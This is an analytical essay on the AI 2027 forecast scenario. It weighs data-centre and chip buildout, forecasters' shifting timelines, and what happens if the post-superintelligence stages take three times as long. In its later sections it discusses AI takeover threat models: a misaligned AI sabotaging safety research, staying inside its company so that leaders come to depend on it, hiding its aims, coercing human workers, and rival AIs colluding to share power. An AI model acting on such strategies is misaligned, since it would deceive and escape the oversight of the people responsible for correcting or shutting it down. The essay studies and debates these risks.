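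The faster spending has also made tech companies rely more on borrowed money. In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash generated by their businesses in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had already raised more than $100 billion in debt by the spring, according to the Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. In November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was making the world's financial system riskier, partly because the financing is circular and hard for outsiders to follow. In one circular deal, Google agreed in April to invest $40 billion in Anthropic, which rents computing power from Google.

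Lee and Greenbaum describe how construction delays could become a financial problem. If many projects stall at once, investors' concern may shift from when the data centres will open to whether customers will ever pay for them, and companies would then cut their plans. They think the industry is closer to ordinary delays than to this outcome, but that "the buffer is not wide". Satariano and colleagues note that the railway, electrification and internet booms all ended in downturns before the technology paid off.

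So far, AI companies have been short of computing power rather than customers. The price of renting an H100 rose about 30% between November 2025 and the spring of 2026, even though the chip dates from 2022. The scenario's leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of that year and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. BloombergNEF estimates gross margins of 30–40% at Anthropic and OpenAI, lower than for most software. Those margins suggest that both companies earn more from selling AI than they spend on running it, before the cost of developing new models.

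The bigger financial test comes after 2027. Lee and Greenbaum have spending rise about 16% a year from 2026, to $1.6 trillion a year by 2031, which they describe as a way to test assumptions, not a forecast. Chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continues, 16% more money would buy about 1.5 times as much computing each year, well below the present growth of 2.5 times a year.

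The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI points out that this can't continue forever. Once they have most of the world's computing power, growing it fourfold a year would require their yearly spending to more than double every year from a trillion dollars. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy, as it does in *AI 2027*.

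### Scorecards for Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's essays are now two and a half years old, and their infrastructure forecasts have held up well. He expected the largest training cluster to reach about 1 GW and a million H100 equivalents around 2026, and Colossus 2 passed both this year. He also expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026. The actual figure is about 50% higher.

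He forecast that companies would use a site this large for one training run, not just build it. In June 2025 Nathan Delisle checked the essays' arithmetic and found the predicted growth in computing used for training roughly right, although individual models varied widely around the trend. Yet the AI Futures Project estimated that a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, no company had trained a model with substantially more computing. The group stressed that it was very unsure, since companies publish little about this. If the estimate was right, companies were using their new chips for other work, such as serving customers and running experiments.

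Aschenbrenner's other forecasts have done less well. He expected freely downloadable models to fall behind as companies guarded their methods, but those models are still close. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best of them was six or seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking tasks. He also sketched AI revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2026. Jamie Harris, who graded the essays in March 2026, put the figure at no more than about $60 billion, though Anthropic's growth since then suggests the forecast was early rather than badly wrong. The deadline for his best-known claim, that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, is still a year away.

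### Why good grades on chips say little about robots

Dean's forecasts for 2025 succeeded largely because he could draw on public information. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of AI spending for that year, Amazon $100 billion of total investment, Google $75 billion and Meta $65 billion, and he used these figures to estimate how many chips each would buy. He based his production forecast mainly on a long trend in chip performance and the suppliers' expansion plans. He had to judge whether companies would do what they said and whether growth would continue, and both judgments were right or slightly cautious.

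Nothing comparable exists for the forecast of a million robots a month in 2028. No company has announced that output, and the forecast depends on a superintelligence to direct the work, so accurate forecasts of ordinary chip orders are almost no evidence for it. If Dean had been wrong about chips, that would have been a reason to doubt the robot forecast, because the scenario needs the chips first.

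Graders can't check the robot claim before the end of 2028, and will have to wait longer if superintelligence arrives late. Until then, scorecards will mostly contain claims with near dates and clear numbers, which were the easiest to forecast. A scenario could therefore have an excellent record through the end of 2027 and still be wrong by years about everything after that.

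## Weighing dynamics against timing in a compressed scenario

A scenario's dates can be wrong because everything happens later than forecast or because the gaps between events are longer than forecast. If superintelligence arrives in 2030 and production reaches a million robots a month a year later, the events of *AI 2027* happen three years late but little else about the scenario changes. If superintelligence arrives on time, in December 2027, but production doesn't reach a million robots a month until the end of 2030, governments, rivals and workers have two extra years to react to a superintelligence that already exists.

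Starting later has little effect on a scenario's dynamics, meaning its claims about which developments drive which others. Longer gaps between developments can do more damage, because some of the causes in *AI 2027* depend on events happening quickly. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on after its staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, largely because China is only a few months behind. With a three-year lead, the committee that made this decision might have voted to slow down. Readers who distrust the dates therefore have to work out which causal claims depend on the short timeline before they accept the rest of the scenario.

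### Why a step-by-step story runs fast

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* by asking, one period at a time, what would most plausibly happen next. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that this method leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of scheduling a project as if nothing will go wrong. At any single step, probably nothing will go wrong, but over a whole project something usually does, such as a war, a tariff on chips or a strict new law.

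Delays tend to outweigh early finishes, because a step that should take three months can finish at most three months early but can easily finish two years late. The most likely year for a milestone therefore tends to fall before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the milestone has an 80% chance of coming later, and the cumulative probability passes 50% only in 2030. Harms found roughly this shape in prediction markets on human-level AI soon after the scenario came out, with a peak around the end of 2027 and a median in 2031.

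Lifland described a related problem on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it, even though the chance that it happens at least once in the 32 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 62%. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more strange events, though critics would have called any particular one far-fetched.

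In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw roughly a one-in-five chance of things going that fast or faster. The team also had a practical reason for keeping the 2027 date. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and changing the story to match would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland says the chip figures were easy to adjust.

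Harms's argument fits construction better than software. Of the five data centres that Epoch AI expected to pass a gigawatt in 2026, none did so early. But forecasters have often underestimated progress in AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events), AI researchers and he himself had mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18.

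### How the forecasters' dates have moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

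| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported the January figures as a large retreat. The group replied that the newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said the most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029 for both him and Kokotajlo.

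The forecasts reversed direction in the spring because AI had improved at programming faster than the group expected. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), three methods of estimating when AI would fully automate coding gave Kokotajlo roughly the same answer, and his dates barely changed. They changed a great deal in November, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. The researchers would not have been surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to three times, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

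Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the odds of reaching that point before 2029 at 50%.

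The new estimate relies on evidence that outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ramez Naam, a critic of such forecasts, uses figures that other companies have published. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data on how OpenAI's staff use AI show the length of task it can handle growing far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose view is somewhere in between, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under half in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

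Within 20 months, the group's dates for the start of the story moved several years later and then most of the way back. Gas turbine wait times and fab construction times did not fluctuate like that. Someone revising *AI 2027* in December 2026 would have reason to keep its date for automated AI research and allow more time for nearly everything after it.

The differences between published median dates are a poor guide to how long the gaps should be, though. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median was about 2032 for fully automated coding and 2035 for expert-level AI, but his median for the time between them was only about 15 months. The figures differ because he gives some weight to cases in which one stage or the other takes a decade or more, and those cases push the median date for expert-level AI later by more than they change the median gap.

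### Limits on AI progress and limits on automation

Alexander divides the obstacles to rapid change into two bottlenecks. Some obstacles, such as too few chips, slow AI progress. Others, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories, slow the automation of the economy. People who take both bottlenecks seriously expect slightly better AI to automate a little more of the economy, including some chip production, and the extra chips to make AI slightly better again. Each cycle would take at least as long as building a fab, so the whole process would take decades.

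Kokotajlo and colleagues reject the idea that physical infrastructure limits AI progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, about half of the improvement in AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. If AI researchers made that half advance ten times faster while the number of chips stayed the same, AI would improve about five times as fast. This software-driven acceleration is how the scenario reaches superintelligence without needing new factories first.

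Critics answer that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Alexander accepts that this slows things down, but he thinks smarter and faster researchers would still get more out of each experiment. The team also asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no extra chips, and most said somewhat faster. Those answers give little support for a one-year explosion, which the scenario reaches by assuming that many small gains compound. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project lowered its odds of a very fast explosion after updating its forecast to include the time companies need to train a new model before they benefit from an improved algorithm.

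METR's estimate is stronger evidence than the survey because it concerns a company whose research has already sped up. If the estimate is right, the turning point in *AI 2027* requires little new construction. OpenBrain's human and AI researchers use chips from existing fabs in data centres where construction had started by 2026. Alexander describes the result as a data centre full of superintelligences in a world that hasn't otherwise changed.

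From that point the limits on automation apply in full. The special zones of 2028, the weapons of 2029 and the robot economy of 2030 all depend on pouring concrete, shipping machine tools and connecting power. Fab schedules, turbine queues and the shortage of precision gears are therefore good evidence against the dates from 2028 onwards, but poor evidence against superintelligence in 2027.

Chips could still delay superintelligence if software-driven acceleration turns out weaker than forecast. Lifland expects growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow sharply in the 2030s. If AI hasn't automated AI research by then, each further step will take longer, which is one reason his forecasts extend so far into the future.

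### Tripling the years after superintelligence

In the scenario's race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the AI takes over in mid-2030, two and a half years later. One way to test the story is to keep the first date and triple the length of every physical stage after it.

| Event | Time after superintelligence in *AI 2027* | Three times as long | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special zones are building factories | About 6 months | 18 months | Mid-2029 |
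| A million robots a month | 1 year | 3 years | End of 2030 |
| The US and China are heavily armed | 1–2 years | 3–6 years | 2031–2033 |
| The robot economy expands without people | A little over 2 years | 6–7 years | 2034 |
| The AI takes over | 2½ years | 7½ years | Mid-2035 |

Three is a reasonable number to try. The new date for a million robots a month is about when Epoch AI's estimates have ordinary managers reaching that rate. In Binder's middle case, a fully automated American economy quadruples its energy output by mid-2034. Some people would stretch the story much further. Cotra and Lee debated how soon AI could keep itself running and growing without any human labour. Cotra thought it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median was 50 years.

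If superintelligence arrived in 2030 rather than 2028, the scenario's timeline would probably need less stretching. Companies should have opened more fabs, power plants and gear factories by then, even without a rush to build robots, so construction would start from a larger base.

On a longer timetable, leaders would still have a reason to pursue an arms race, but a year of caution would set them back much less. Alexander argues that no government could risk automating half-heartedly while its rival automated completely, and he illustrates this with economies growing at 25% and 50% a year. If the two economies started at the same size, the faster-growing one would be twice as large in just under four years. If everything happened three times more slowly, that would take more than eleven years.

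Reliance on AI advice can grow on computers that companies already own, so it doesn't depend on factories. Lifland expects the leading company to hand nearly all its strategic decisions to its AI within months, because the AI would be so obviously better at them. Senior officials would follow after seeing colleagues who used it get far more done.

The order of events stays the same too. AI speeds up AI research, then directs human workers, then runs robot factories, and finally no longer needs people. The main difference is a longer gap between the software and the hardware. Governments could have AI hackers and AI military planners in 2028 but might not have large numbers of new missiles until the early 2030s.

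Several other things change a good deal:

- The AI depends on human industry for much longer. By mid-2030, chips installed in 2027 would be only about three years old. Patel's cost estimate for an H100 assumes five years of use, so by 2035 the AI would be running mostly on newer chips, which people at TSMC, ASML and their suppliers would have had to keep making.
- American voters get more chances to change course. One federal election falls between December 2027 and mid-2030. Four fall between December 2027 and mid-2035, including two presidential ones.
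- A short lead buys less industry. If a robot economy doubles every year, a country that starts three months before its rival is about 19% ahead at any given moment. If it doubles every three years, the lead is about 6%.

The calculation for industry doesn't apply to software. Lifland thinks a company even two months ahead during a rapid intelligence explosion could have far better AI than its nearest competitor. It might buy up rivals' chips, which would be worth much more to it, or use its AI to win over the government. So a short lead matters most if the leader can do something decisive before building any physical infrastructure. Otherwise, the rival's AI will catch up while both are still waiting for electrical transformers.

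### Does a delay change the outcome?

People who think the extra years change little usually believe the outcome is settled before construction starts. Lifland puts the scenario's point of no return at the end of 2027. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked why such a capable AI would then wait more than two years, Lifland said the team hadn't thought very hard about the exact timing. The AI is already in control, so it loses little by waiting until it is extremely sure that its robots, factories and power plants can keep it going without people. If it would wait two and a half years for that, it would presumably also wait seven and a half.

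How much the wait matters depends on whether people could still take back control. If they have a 10% chance of doing so each year, the AI has a 77% chance of keeping control for two and a half years, but only a 45% chance of keeping it for seven and a half. If the yearly chance is 1%, those figures are 98% and 93%. Lifland's team assumed that the risk to the AI was extremely low, in which case slow factories barely help people. They would help a lot if the yearly chance is closer to 10%.

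A group of computer scientists argues that *AI 2027* gets more than the dates wrong. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but which people adapted to and controlled. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) describes many causal steps between a more capable AI and any effect on society. People have to deploy the AI before it can do much good or harm, and they can shape what happens at each stage of deployment.

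If they are right, the outcome depends partly on the timing. A committee vote can settle the future in *AI 2027* because the decisive events happen within weeks. If the same events took fifteen years, courts, regulators, insurers and rival companies would all have time to influence the outcome. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Their example is medicine, where AI may well find new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They want to know how testing could be made quicker, rather than treating the delay as fixed.

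Organisations move at very different speeds. An employee can start using an AI coding tool on a laptop, whereas the US Army was still qualifying drone pilots after its drones had begun to arrive. The second half of *AI 2027* looks more like the Army's situation.

The critics also have some evidence that Kokotajlo predicts technology better than he predicts society. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that became well known for its accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its predictions about technology were eerily good, but they say its predictions about social effects were wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. The AI Futures Project's August review found something similar in *AI 2027*. The scenario correctly predicted that AI would be automating a lot of programming by early 2026, but it also predicted that China's government would have merged the country's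 AI projects by now, which hasn't happened, and the leading American companies hadn't reached the level of security it described.

This is a good reason to trust the scenario's claims about technology more than its claims about what governments will do, but not to throw out the whole story. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view would be proved wrong if AI as capable as top humans at virtually everything were built and deployed within a decade. The AI 2027 team agreed that AI will behave much like other technologies until it gets close to that point.

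They still disagree about whether a laboratory could build such an AI without years of real-world feedback. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended research. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. METR's findings at Anthropic give some support to the AI Futures Project's view of progress, but doing research twice as fast doesn't show that a company's AI can run a steel mill or a ministry.

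Much of the disagreement over delay is about whether the extra years fall before or after superintelligence. Harms recalls Kokotajlo being far less pessimistic about superintelligence arriving after 2030 than before 2030. Lifland thinks many years of slower development are needed to make the risk very small, because researchers would need the time to learn how to give an AI the goals they intend. He adds that the American lead over China is far too short for the US to slow down for that long alone.

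Even a fairly strict rule that made companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by only about two months, according to Lifland's (2026) estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Tripling construction times would add five years, but only after the AI's goals were set, so the extra time would help only if people could still correct the AI or switch it off.

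### Could an AI take control before it had robots?

An AI doesn't need robots to gain influence if people are willing to act on its advice, just as human rulers have always governed through other people. Lifland explains why the misaligned AI in *AI 2027*, whose goals conflict with its makers', stays inside the company instead of escaping. The leading companies own most AI chips, so an escaped AI would have little to run on and would fall behind the ones still inside. By staying and being useful, the AI gets the company, and then the government, to depend on it, and it ends up directing the most powerful people in the world.

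Some forecasters think the danger could come even sooner. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in November that there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. No special economic zone or robot factory could be ready by then, so on this view the AI would need only the computers, networks and people that already exist. Mother Jones calls the forecast of a government overthrow by May an outlier, even among the small group of people who worry about AI takeover.

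An AI that rules through people is vulnerable because it needs them to keep cooperating. Cotra imagines an AI population maintained by a thousand or so unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them, while millions of robots do the rest. Lee thinks a society run this way could be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can replace people. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, from Chilean mines to crawl spaces under houses, and he hopes they would refuse.

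Chips would be the hardest thing to keep making. Lee asks how long the rest of humanity would need to restart the world's fabs if every semiconductor worker vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take decades, because much of what those workers know isn't written down. Cotra replies that AI companies have a strong incentive to train their systems on that knowledge, since chip production is holding them back. If she is right, the AI could learn to run a fab while people still worked there. If not, a strike at a few companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands could gradually cut off its supply of new hardware.

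Competing AIs are another obstacle. In the story, OpenBrain is well ahead of its American rivals, but the group's own grading put the real leader's advantage at two months at most. If three companies were level, each one's AI might influence only part of the government, and the others could watch it for misbehaviour. Lifland points out that this helps only if some of the AIs are trustworthy, because three misaligned AIs might agree to share power.

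"Takeover" therefore covers two events that could come years apart. An AI could gain control over important decisions with today's hardware, perhaps within months of becoming superintelligent. But it couldn't safely do without people until it had its own industry, which is why Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for an AI to wipe out humanity. In the stretched version of *AI 2027*, about six years separate the two events, and the AI would have to keep millions of people working for it throughout, either by hiding its aims or by deterring disobedience.

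### Questions to ask of a scenario

Many arguments about scenarios start because readers take a date to mean something its author didn't intend. Asking a few questions can help readers avoid this and find out how much of the story depends on its speed.

- Is the date the most likely year, the median or a deliberately fast case? For *AI 2027* it was the most likely year.
- What exactly is supposed to happen by then? Lifland's medians for fully automated coding and for superintelligence were about four years apart in the AXRP interview.
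- Does the forecast assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose? Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts have. If governments impose a pause and superintelligence arrives late, that won't show that the forecast was wrong.
- Which events need something physical that doesn't exist yet? For each one, work out when somebody would have had to order it. If that date has passed and nobody did, the event will be late however clever the AI is.
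- What happens if every gap is three times as long? If an outcome depends on people having no time to respond, a longer gap could change the ending as well as the date.
- At what point can people no longer change the outcome, and what makes that so? A point of no return that depends on robots should move when the robots are late. One that depends on officials trusting an AI's advice may not.
- Would a plan based on the scenario still work if it were several years out? Zvi thinks a plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is a bad one, and so is a plan with no fallback if the important events come later.
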